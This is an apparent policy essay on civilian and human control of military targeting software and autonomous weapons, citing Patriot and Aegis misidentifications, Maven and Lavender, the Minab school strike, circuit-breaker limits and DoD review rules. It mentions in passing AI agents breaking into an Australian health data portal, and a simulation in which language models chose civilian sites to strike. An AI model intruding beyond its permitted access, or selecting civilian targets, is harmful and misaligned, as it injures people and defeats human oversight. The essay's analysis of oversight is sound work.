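The Tornado case is a better reply to Santoro. Patriot's criteria were set in advance, as he recommends, and they were wrong for that war. The inquiry thought a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the jet as friendly. As Santoro says, his argument is strongest when the operator has no more information than the system. The officers who exposed NORAD's false alarms in 1979 and 1980 could check separate sensor data, and their intervention worked.

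Santoro also asks why a stressed person would handle a new situation better than software trained on extensive data. Often they wouldn't, but a person who is unsure can hold fire when there is time. Software does so only if its designers gave it a way to detect unfamiliar cases.

Hill and Gerras describe a plausible danger but support it mainly with psychological theory, a television comedy about a conveyor belt, and reports of Israeli targeting in Gaza. Operator overload is also a reason to limit the number of targets or slow the system down, so it doesn't by itself justify removing people.

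A legal minimum can give operators only time. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes meaningful control as also requiring that people understand the system and can intervene effectively. Delay is most useful when new evidence is likely to arrive in the meantime, as in the Tornado case. But if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew.

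### What an operator's veto supervises

An operator with a veto checks whether the machine has recognised one target correctly and whether attacking it fits the orders. The operator does not write the orders or decide why the weapon is there, and in 1988 higher authorities made those decisions. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake in May 1987, American commanders in the Persian Gulf received revised rules of engagement stressing that they did not have to be shot at before responding. The government had also decided to escort Kuwaiti tankers through the Gulf and to send an Aegis cruiser there to protect against Iranian missiles.

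The regional command first sent airline schedules to its ships on 28 June 1988, five days before the shoot-down. Air traffic controllers in Oman alone were handling about 1,775 commercial flights a week. A civilian official could have asked months earlier how a ship was supposed to recognise an airliner.

The operator answers to a military commander and belongs to the force that civilians are meant to control. Voters have not authorised a missile crew to decide how much risk to airliners the country should accept. A crew that obeys its rules also cannot correct a bad one. The Patriot crew in Kuwait followed its rules and killed two allies, and the British inquiry found that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft mistaken for a missile.

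A minister can set rules for these weapons, including when crews may use the automatic mode, what evidence they need besides the machine's label, and how much risk the stored criteria may pose to friendly and civilian aircraft. Testing Patriot's criteria against ordinary air traffic before the invasion of Iraq could have shown how it would label a jet descending to land at a base in Kuwait.

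## Human approval of targets proposed by AI

A decision-support system ranks possible targets and suggests a weapon for each, and a person then approves or rejects each proposal. The system does not fire weapons itself, but its proposals can change what an army attacks. Formally, requiring approval gives people more control than a veto over a Patriot battery does, because no strike goes ahead without their consent. Their actual control depends on how long they look at each proposal and what evidence they can see.

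### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a tool for searching drone footage and has since grown into the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by the data company Palantir. In Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, calls it "essentially an overlay". The software combines satellite images, other sensor data, intelligence on enemy troops and the positions of American forces.

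The system draws on more than 150 sources. Once staff have a possible target, the software compares the weapons available and offers the commander several ways to strike. Staff can also question it in ordinary language through a large language model, which early in the war with Iran was Anthropic's Claude. People familiar with the operations said it had become central to them, according to Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*.

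The war roughly doubled Maven's use. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a senior Pentagon official who said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Another official said it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, by then head of Central Command, said AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Some of this speed protected people. The head of Air Force special operations said threat warnings that used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit now took two or three seconds.

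Central Command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that AI did the first screening of incoming data and picked out "points of interest", while people chose the targets. All these accounts come from officials who run or promote the system. The Pentagon has not published how many of the 13,000 targets Maven proposed, how many proposals staff rejected, or how many were wrong.

### Twenty seconds or half an hour

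In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), it marked tens of thousands of people. One anonymous source said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. Officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind the system's choice.

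The Israeli military (IDF) disputes this. It told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people cleared for attack. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm from each strike.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. Software can gather the data in both accounts, which differ on what people did next. A directive can require an independent examination, and a tired analyst can still spend only 20 seconds on it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't settle the dispute unless the military gives them access to its systems.

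The number of reviewers needed for a shift is the number of proposals multiplied by the time each one takes to review, divided by the length of the shift.

| Time per proposal | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 proposals | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | Less than 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 | About 4 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | About 21 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | About 63 |

At Lavender's reported pace, one person could approve a thousand targets in less than a working day. Reviewing each for half an hour would take 63 people a full working day, which is a large number of analysts but not an impossible one for a regional command at war. The Iran campaign averaged 340 targets a day, which about 21 people could review at half an hour each, though they would need more time if the software proposed several targets for each one struck.

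An Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. Review becomes feasible if the military adds reviewers or accepts fewer targets. Unlike a destroyer captain, who has 15 seconds because of the missile's speed, an analyst considering a building that has stood for ten years has 20 seconds because somebody decided how many targets to strike and how many people to employ.

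Some military planners think human review slows targeting too much. According to the +972 article reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *'Lavender'* (2024), a man +972 identified as the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit complained in a 2021 book of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) reports that the American programme behind Maven aimed for a thousand decisions an hour. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* says that 20 soldiers in exercises did work that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If those 20 split a thousand decisions an hour equally, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

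A short check can also test for the wrong thing. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites a legal scholar's statement that only around 90% of the targets identified in Gaza were legitimate. At that rate, a list of 1,000 names contains about 100 mistakes. A reviewer who only confirms that each person is male would remove the women on the list but approve every wrongly identified man.

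### The school in Minab

The Minab school was a fixed building that reviewers could have examined without time pressure. The fullest account of the strike is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, killing at least 123 children.

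Staff had entered the site into Maven under its old label as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take staff hours, and Maven cut much of that work to a few minutes. Some people at Central Command expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence but could not explain why. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

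This account does not fit easily with CNN's report that the targeting platform did issue alerts about old records and that commanders set them aside. Maven may have flagged a record as old without detecting that the building had become a school. The inquiry's report could settle the question, but as of September the Pentagon had not released it.

No rule required specialists in preventing civilian harm to review targets. They had done so routinely in recent years, but none of them reviewed this one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams across the Pentagon by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. At half an hour per target, ten people could check 1,000 targets in a little over six working days, while one person would need about three months. According to the Los Angeles Times article, it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about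 the school. A reviewer who looked at a recent photograph would have had a good chance of spotting the problem, because commercial satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

| Claim about the strike | Evidence |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Weapons analysts identified Tomahawk fragments, and officials in the inquiry agree. The government has not publicly accepted responsibility |
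| The target record was years out of date | Satellite images show the changes to the site, and officials describe the uncorrected record |
| The site went through Maven, and some staff relied on it too heavily | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |
| Maven malfunctioned | No public evidence, and Palantir denies it |
| Claude chose the school as a target | Speculation |

The claim that Claude had identified the school as a target spread quickly. In April Küsters and Conradie wrote that this "appears increasingly certain", citing a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline said that AI had got the blame and the truth was "far more worrying". Later reporting does not support the claim. Marijan concludes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that outdated intelligence, rather than AI itself, was likely responsible.

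American targeting staff made a similar mistake with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, using an outdated map and no AI. The evidence for AI's part in Minab is indirect. Software let a small staff prepare a very long target list in a short time, and some of the staff relied on it for a check that it apparently did not perform.

### Can the software reduce errors?

The same software might have saved the school if it had been used to check the target. A program can compare 150 data sources for each of a thousand targets, which no analyst can do. It could look for a newer image, or for a record in another database, such as the one where an analyst noted changes at Minab in 2019. Targeting experts have suggested automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps, with a person examining any mismatch. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind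 a target for reasons to disqualify the target. One person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many.

Supporters also hope that automation will leave people more time for difficult judgements. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, compares this with the launch of a fighter from an aircraft carrier, when Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer does better without them. She argues that putting a human in front of every machine gives a false sense of security, and that a badly designed task can make accidents more likely. But engineers can test a catapult launch repeatedly and see at once whether it worked, while an army may never learn whether a man it killed was a militant.

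Marijan worries that approval becomes a mere procedure when proposals arrive faster than people can question them. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. Küsters and Conradie find no evidence that AI targeting has reduced civilian deaths. This claim is better supported than what they say about Claude, since neither the American nor the Israeli military has published figures that would show a reduction.

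If software cuts the preparation of a target from four hours to five minutes, staff can spend the other 235 minutes checking that target or preparing 47 more. In Iran, commanders seem mostly to have chosen to prepare more targets. Cooper described the opening attack as nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003.

More targets did not bring the result leaders had expected. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that in November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers were using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Targeting software is not built to judge whether hitting more targets will win a war. That is a question for civilian leaders, much like the one McNamara could have asked about North Vietnam's supplies.

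Militaries should adopt automatic checks that can only remove or delay a target before adopting tools that add more targets. Wrongly removing a target can let an enemy position survive, which is less serious than destroying a school that was wrongly added. Even these checks carry a risk, because staff who know that a program looks for errors may look less carefully themselves. Some staff at Central Command relied on such a check in the mistaken belief that it already existed.

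### The revised targeting doctrine

In April 2026, weeks after the Minab strike, the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine for choosing targets. Bloomberg revealed the changes in June, in an article republished by NDTV. According to the doctrine, a human starts each action in current systems. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

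If strikes proposed by AI went ahead unless a person objected, human operators could veto a strike, but their consent would no longer be required. A Patriot crew makes this change when it switches its launchers to automatic mode. A target could then be attacked even though nobody had time to read the proposal.

The document also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. It keeps commanders responsible for what they strike, whichever automated tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

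Both statements can be true, because the official was describing current practice and the new chapter describes a possible future. People can still disagree about which decisions are "critical" and therefore need a human. Outsiders will find it hard to follow the change because the Pentagon has not released the doctrine, although it is unclassified. The latest public version dates from 2018.

### Software as a weapon

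The Pentagon requires autonomous weapons to pass a special review, but its rules exclude software that only proposes targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this overlooks the shift of lethal decisions to software. The Pentagon's directive, now under revision, defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, but officials tend to picture a drone. If a program combines the data, picks the target and determines when the drone strikes, the drone only delivers the explosive. CSIS would therefore count any software that can select and engage targets without a human operator as a weapon in its own right.

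CSIS expects such software soon, partly because drones require a lot of labour. In Ukraine, a single small-drone strike can occupy three to six people, and Ukrainian forces use hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

CSIS is right about the gap, but its definition would not close it. Maven would still fall outside the definition because a person approves each target, even if that approval takes only 20 seconds. CSIS also writes that the rules would then cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader and might include a navigation program. A better test would be whether the software proposes or ranks targets, regardless of who gives the final approval. Just Security, which wants the directive updated rather than overhauled, also finds it unclear where AI that suggests courses of action to a commander belongs.

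Counting the software as a weapon would give the Pentagon a reason to test each model before relying on it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) shows what such a test might measure. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which language models acted for the countries involved, and counted the civilian sites they chose to attack. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 per simulation, and Google's Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. These were older, general-purpose models with no military adaptation, so the results don't describe Maven, but they suggest that replacing one model with another can change how much danger civilians face. In the spring of 2026, the Pentagon was considering models from Google, OpenAI and xAI to replace Claude in Maven.

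### What a civilian supervisor can set and measure

A minister can't read 340 target files a day, but can decide how carefully other people must read them. The simplest rule is to limit the number of proposals each reviewer handles. If a building requires at least half an hour of review, one reviewer can handle at most 16 in an eight-hour shift, and a commander who wants to strike more buildings needs more reviewers. Mobile launchers would need a shorter minimum review time.

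The system's logs can show how long each approval took, but an average can hide very short reviews. A reviewer who spends an hour on each of ten cases and five seconds on each of ninety others averages about six minutes. The supervisor should ask what share of approvals took less than a minute. Reviewers can also leave a file open without reading it, so the log should record whether they opened the images and reports behind the proposal.

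Rejection rates alone don't show how often reviewers catch the software's mistakes. Reviewers will reject 1% of proposals if the software is wrong 1% of the time and they catch every mistake, or if it is wrong 10% of the time and they catch one mistake in ten. Airports face a similar problem with bag searches, so some project fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether the staff notice.

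A headquarters could plant false target files in the same way, as long as separate software kept them from reaching a weapon. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors. If the targeting software is wrong in 2% of cases, a thousand proposals would contain 20 real errors, and at the same rate reviewers would miss about eight of them. The planted files should include old records that look in order, since reviewers passed one of those at Minab.

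A second team should also re-check a random sample of approved targets, before the strike if there is time. The team needs evidence from outside the target database, because the database listed the school as a military site. Checking 300 targets at half an hour each takes 150 hours. The supervisor can also ask for the age of the newest image of every fixed target on the list, which a computer can report in seconds.

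Civilian supervision works only if the military keeps records that outsiders can use. Marijan calls for records of decisions by operators, commanders and legal advisers, in a form that allows independent review. She describes the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in 2024. He is the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged using AI to help with targeting, and it took an investigation by The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars to identify him.

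## Automatic limits and halts

With enough staff, human reviewers can keep up with 340 targets a day, but not with software that answers a computer intrusion within a second or drones that find and attack vehicles by themselves. For these systems, a supervisor can set limits beforehand and have a second program enforce them. This program runs as fast as the one it checks, and its task is simpler. For a drone, it checks only whether the drone is inside a boundary, how often it has attacked and whether its time limit has passed, not whether a target is worth attacking.

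### What happens at a limit

Rules written for people contain similar limits, but a person who reaches one can think about what to do next, whereas a machine needs instructions. It could be instructed, for example, to stop, return to base, hold fire while it keeps watching, or ask a person for permission.

Suppose a minister allows six armed drones to hunt for mobile rocket launchers:

| Limit | Setting | What a drone does on reaching it |
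|---|---|---|
| Area | A square 20 km across, excluding one town | Turns back |
| Duration | 90 minutes | Returns to base |
| Number of attacks | One per drone, six in total | Holds fire and asks |
| Target type | Launchers that both camera and radar recognise | Holds fire, and asks if the sensors disagree |
| Contact | 60 seconds without a signal | Holds fire, and returns after ten minutes |

Twelve minutes into the mission, one drone finds a launcher and destroys it. At minute 25 another drone follows a launcher to the edge of the town and turns back, so the launcher escapes. At minute 40 a third drone's camera and radar give conflicting readings of a vehicle. It sends a picture to an operator, who recognises a mobile crane. By minute 50 every drone has used its one attack, and the group requests more. The commander is still studying the pictures, in which three of the targets appear to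 be inflatable decoys, when jamming cuts the link at minute 55. With no reply, which counts as a refusal, the drones turn for home ten minutes later.

Each drone has its own allowance because drones that lose contact can't keep a shared count. If each of six drones could attack up to the group's limit of six, together they could make 36 attacks. The area limit can also fail, because a drone that receives false satellite navigation signals may cross the boundary without detecting it.

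Unlike a periodic review, a cap on the number of attacks limits the harm from a fault that nobody has noticed. In this mission, faulty software could make at most six wrong attacks before a person looked at the results. But the cap also interrupts software that is working well.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Automatic halts are best documented in financial markets, where exchanges record the exact time of every trade. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment fund began selling E-Minis, contracts that track an index of large American companies. Its program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts at first and then sold them too. Their selling raised the volume, so the fund's program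 sold faster.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The pause is meant to interrupt a chain of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not execute any, according to the Institute for Financial Markets. This gave other traders time to make offers. Buyers came back, and prices steadied when trading resumed. The fund's program, which the pause had not stopped, kept selling into a rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

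The timing is strong evidence that the five-second pause helped, though we can't know what would have happened that afternoon without it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

The pause did not cover individual shares, and some of them briefly traded at one cent after the E-Mini had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange automatically slowed trading in falling shares while other exchanges kept trading them. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, said such differences between exchanges had made the disruption worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

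### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a fault in its own software cost Knight Capital, an American trading firm, more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. Staff had installed new code incorrectly and reactivated an old function that did not detect when an order had been filled. The SEC found that the system made more than four million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

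Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. According to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the firm's risk-monitoring tool was not connected to the system that sent orders, so exceeding the firm's limits did not stop any orders. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly.

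A limit on share prices protects the market, but Knight needed a limit on its own trading that cut off its orders. The military counterpart is the cap on attacks, which has to control the weapon directly because commanders can ignore an alert, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike.

### Price bands and the rush to sell

In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any share whose price moved 10% in five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). From 2013, price bands replaced this rule. Exchanges now calculate a share's average price over the previous five minutes and refuse trades too far above or below it. The limit is 5% for most large companies during most of the day. If the average is $100, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105, but trading between those prices continues. If the market stays at one of these limits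 for 15 seconds, every exchange stops trading the share for five minutes.

On 24 August 2015 the bands caused nearly 1,300 halts, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its shares, but they could not work out that value while trading in some of the shares was suspended.

A halt can also hasten the selling it is meant to calm. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam explained in 1994 that investors who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being unable to sell during it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. On 7 January the index reached the 7% limit within minutes of trading resuming after the first halt, and the trading day lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended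 the rule that evening.

Trading halts worked better in the United States. In March 2020 a 7% fall halted the whole stock market on four days, but the market did not reach the next limit, a 13% fall, on any of them. An industry working group found no significant magnet effect. China's limits were only two percentage points apart, which probably encouraged the rush to sell.

Military limits could also make commanders rush. A commander whose permission expires in five minutes has a reason to attack a doubtful target now. The minister could reduce this pressure by making it quick to renew permission for a target that a drone is already following.

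### Scharre's flash war

The defence analyst Paul Scharre fears a "flash war", a military version of the 2010 stock market "flash crash". In *Army of None* (2018), he argues that competition will push countries to let weapons react faster than people can. Each side will keep its software secret, so neither can test how their systems will interact. Successive automatic responses could then escalate a small clash before leaders understand what started it.

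In 2011, two booksellers' simple pricing programs pushed the price of a biology book on Amazon above $23 million before people noticed. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the competitor's, and the competitor's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Together, these rules raised both prices by about 27% each round.

The same multiplication applies to weapons. Suppose side A's system responds to every ten attacks with nine, and side B's responds to every ten with fifteen. Each round then multiplies the number of attacks by 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so after ten rounds there are about 20 times as many as at the start. A's planners don't know B's ratio, so they can't check whether their system is safe, though they may believe it is because it always launches fewer attacks than it receives.

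There is little evidence for flash wars. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, but nobody has documented a real case. Drones and missiles take time to arrive and their supply is limited, which gives people more time than traders had, but cyber operations have no such delay.

Scharre's scenario also requires each side to let its machines strike back. A ship that only shoots down incoming missiles gives the other side's system no new attack to respond to. A government can therefore remove most of the danger by allowing automatic defence and requiring a person to approve any counterattack. In a computer network, the software could block an intruder and isolate machines on its own side, but would need approval to enter anyone else's.

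Scharre suggests using people as circuit breakers, and the Oxford Political Review essay proposes mandatory human review when a conflict is about to escalate, with built-in delays for the riskiest decisions. Such pauses resemble a minimum decision time for operators, but they would apply to a whole exchange of fire rather than to each shot. An essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, warns that a human step can be a disadvantage against an enemy without one. It cites an industry tracker showing that attackers now exploit newly disclosed software flaws within a day on average, down from about a year in 2021. This is a good argument for repairing one's own computers automatically, but it doesn't justify automatic counterattacks, which are harder to undo.

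### One side stops, the other doesn't

In 2010 the Chicago exchange could stop every buyer and seller of E-Minis at once, but nobody can stop two opposing armies this way. If one army's system halts after ten attacks, the other's can continue, much as other exchanges kept trading the shares that New York had slowed.

A halt on one side can still help. If A goes from answering nine attacks in ten to answering five, the product of the two sides' response rates falls to 0.75 and the exchange dies down, even though B changes nothing. But A then suffers more attacks than it answers, and B may conclude that attacking works.

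An enemy can also trigger limits on purpose. In the drone mission, six inflatable launchers would use up the whole allowance, jamming would send the drones home, and a real launcher would be safe in the excluded town. Markets have a milder form of this problem. US authorities at first found no manipulation behind the 2010 crash, but in 2015 they charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, although many economists doubt that his orders mattered much.

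Exchanges publish their limits, while armed forces can keep theirs secret and change them before an enemy works them out. Legislators who supervise the forces should still see the limits in confidence.

Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades afterwards. Because a killing is irreversible, a limit on lethal attacks has to take effect earlier than a price band does.

### Safe for a drone, dangerous for a ship

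In engineering, a machine's safe state is the condition it should fall back to when something goes wrong. For a drone looking for launchers, that usually means holding fire. The launcher may fire again, but the drone won't hit a bus by mistake. For a ship with missiles approaching, holding fire is dangerous, because a cap that switched off its defences after six shots would let the seventh missile through.

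The ship's limit should therefore change how the system works without shutting it down. After an unusual number of launches, the system could sound an alarm and require consent before firing at anything flying at the height and speed of an airliner, while still firing automatically at objects skimming the sea towards the ship.

The safe state also depends on the threat. During the 2003 Iraq war, holding fire and waiting for a person to decide was the safer setting for a Patriot battery when no missiles were in the air, but not during an attack.

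### Hotlines and the US–China incident channel

Agreements between adversaries can do a little of what a common exchange would. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours, and in 1963 the two governments set up a direct line. President Johnson used it in June 1967, after Israel attacked the American ship *Liberty*, to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the area. In 1972 the two navies agreed on signals and banned mock attacks on each other's ships, which made it less likely that the governments would need the direct line.

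A hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House statement quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) describe it in similar terms, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides then scheduled talks for 27 November.

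Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. He thought one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, as when OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian health data portal. A quick message could help persuade the other government that the break-in was an accident.

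The channel is less suited to a clash between weapons. The first AI talks took place within the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side. If two groups of drones started firing at each other over the South China Sea, the people who could stop them would be in the defence ministries. Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that the two navies already discuss safety at sea under a separate agreement and met in Shanghai in November. These talks could cover how close uncrewed craft may come to each other and what signal would show that one has malfunctioned.

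After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent announced that the two had reached a broader understanding that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says only that AI should remain under human control. Even if both governments keep to Bessent's version, it covers only "major" operations, not the small clashes that would grow into Scharre's flash war.

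### Who sets the limits and who may lift them

The Cipher Brief essay argues that when operators can't check a machine's decisions, more responsibility belongs to the people who decided what it may do. Those people should therefore include a minister. The area, the types of target, the acceptable number of attacks and the ban on automatic counterattacks are all political choices. Engineers can advise on what the software can measure, and commanders on what the mission needs.

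Anyone in the chain of command should be able to tighten a limit or call a halt, because halting an attacking weapon by mistake usually only causes a delay. Only the minister or a named delegate should be able to loosen a limit, and the change should expire after a few hours. The operator, the supplier and the software should have no way to loosen a limit.

A ship's captain under attack still needs an exception for self-defence. The system should record each use and report it to the minister's office once the link is working.

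Militaries should restart systems after a halt more cautiously than exchanges do. The Chicago exchange resumed trading automatically after five seconds, but drone attacks should not resume until someone has looked at what the drones hit. Knight's engineers showed the danger of changing software during an emergency, so until its cause is clear, staff should only be able to switch functions off or narrow the limits.

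The minister's office should also receive a count of how often each unit reaches its limits. If a unit reaches a limit every day, that limit may be too low for the mission, or the software may be attacking things the unit's commander never meant to hit.

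## Reviewing the weapon before it is fielded and after it changes

Limits on where a weapon may fly and how often it may attack reduce the harm it can do, but they don't improve its ability to distinguish a rocket launcher from a crane. Somebody has to test that ability before the weapon is fielded. A government can do this even if it can't examine each decision the weapon later makes, and it can refuse to field a weapon that makes too many mistakes.

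### The Pentagon's two approvals

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The rewritten directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires three senior officials to approve most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input, once before formal development and again before they are fielded for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The under secretaries are civilians, so civilians give two of the three approvals at each stage, and any one official can stop the weapon by refusing.

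| Subject | What officials check before development | What they check before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that they can, with the displays and training they will have |
| Time and area | The weapon will keep to its commander's limits, or else stop or ask | No separate check |
| Failures | The design makes them rare and limits their effects | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in data, surroundings and use |
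| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests covered realistic conditions and enemy action, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The check on reprogramming concerns how quickly engineers can correct a fault, but the directive sets no time limit for this and no maximum error rate. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the Congressional Research Service says the government deliberately keeps flexible. A single standard would suit neither a torpedo nor a small drone, but without one, a lot depends on how strict the three officials are.

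Operator-supervised weapons don't need their approval if they defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and if they target equipment and not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed drones. Ships need such defences, but Aegis and Patriot are among the weapons of this kind, and their crews killed 293 people in the three mistaken shoot-downs of 1988 and 2003. Exempt weapons must still pass ordinary testing and a legal review.

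Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but under the directive a whole class, such as one model of tank, is too broad.

This exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon, not on what its software could do. Anduril, an American arms company, says its Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023, according to Just Security, that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A change in settings or procedure could remove that step. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon in this way without approval, but enforcing the ban requires someone to notice the change.

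The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver. According to AGORA's copy of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the Secretary of Defense has 30 days to tell the congressional defence committees about a waiver, including the reasons for it and its expected duration. If the Pentagon had issued a waiver on the first day of the Iran campaign, it could lawfully have waited until day 30 to tell Congress, after American forces had hit thousands of targets.

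### What outsiders know about the reviews

The Pentagon discloses very little about its weapon reviews. In September 2023 a spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. The yearly report on approvals goes to the congressional defence committees, and since the fiscal 2026 act it must also cover legal reviews. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy could exploit a list of test failures, but the Pentagon could publish the number of weapons it has reviewed, refused or exempted by waiver without revealing much.

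For an October 2026 report, GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. Three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their projects' requirements did not follow the department's principles for responsible AI. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But the office that helps staff apply the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts by February, and GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

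### Legal review under Article 36

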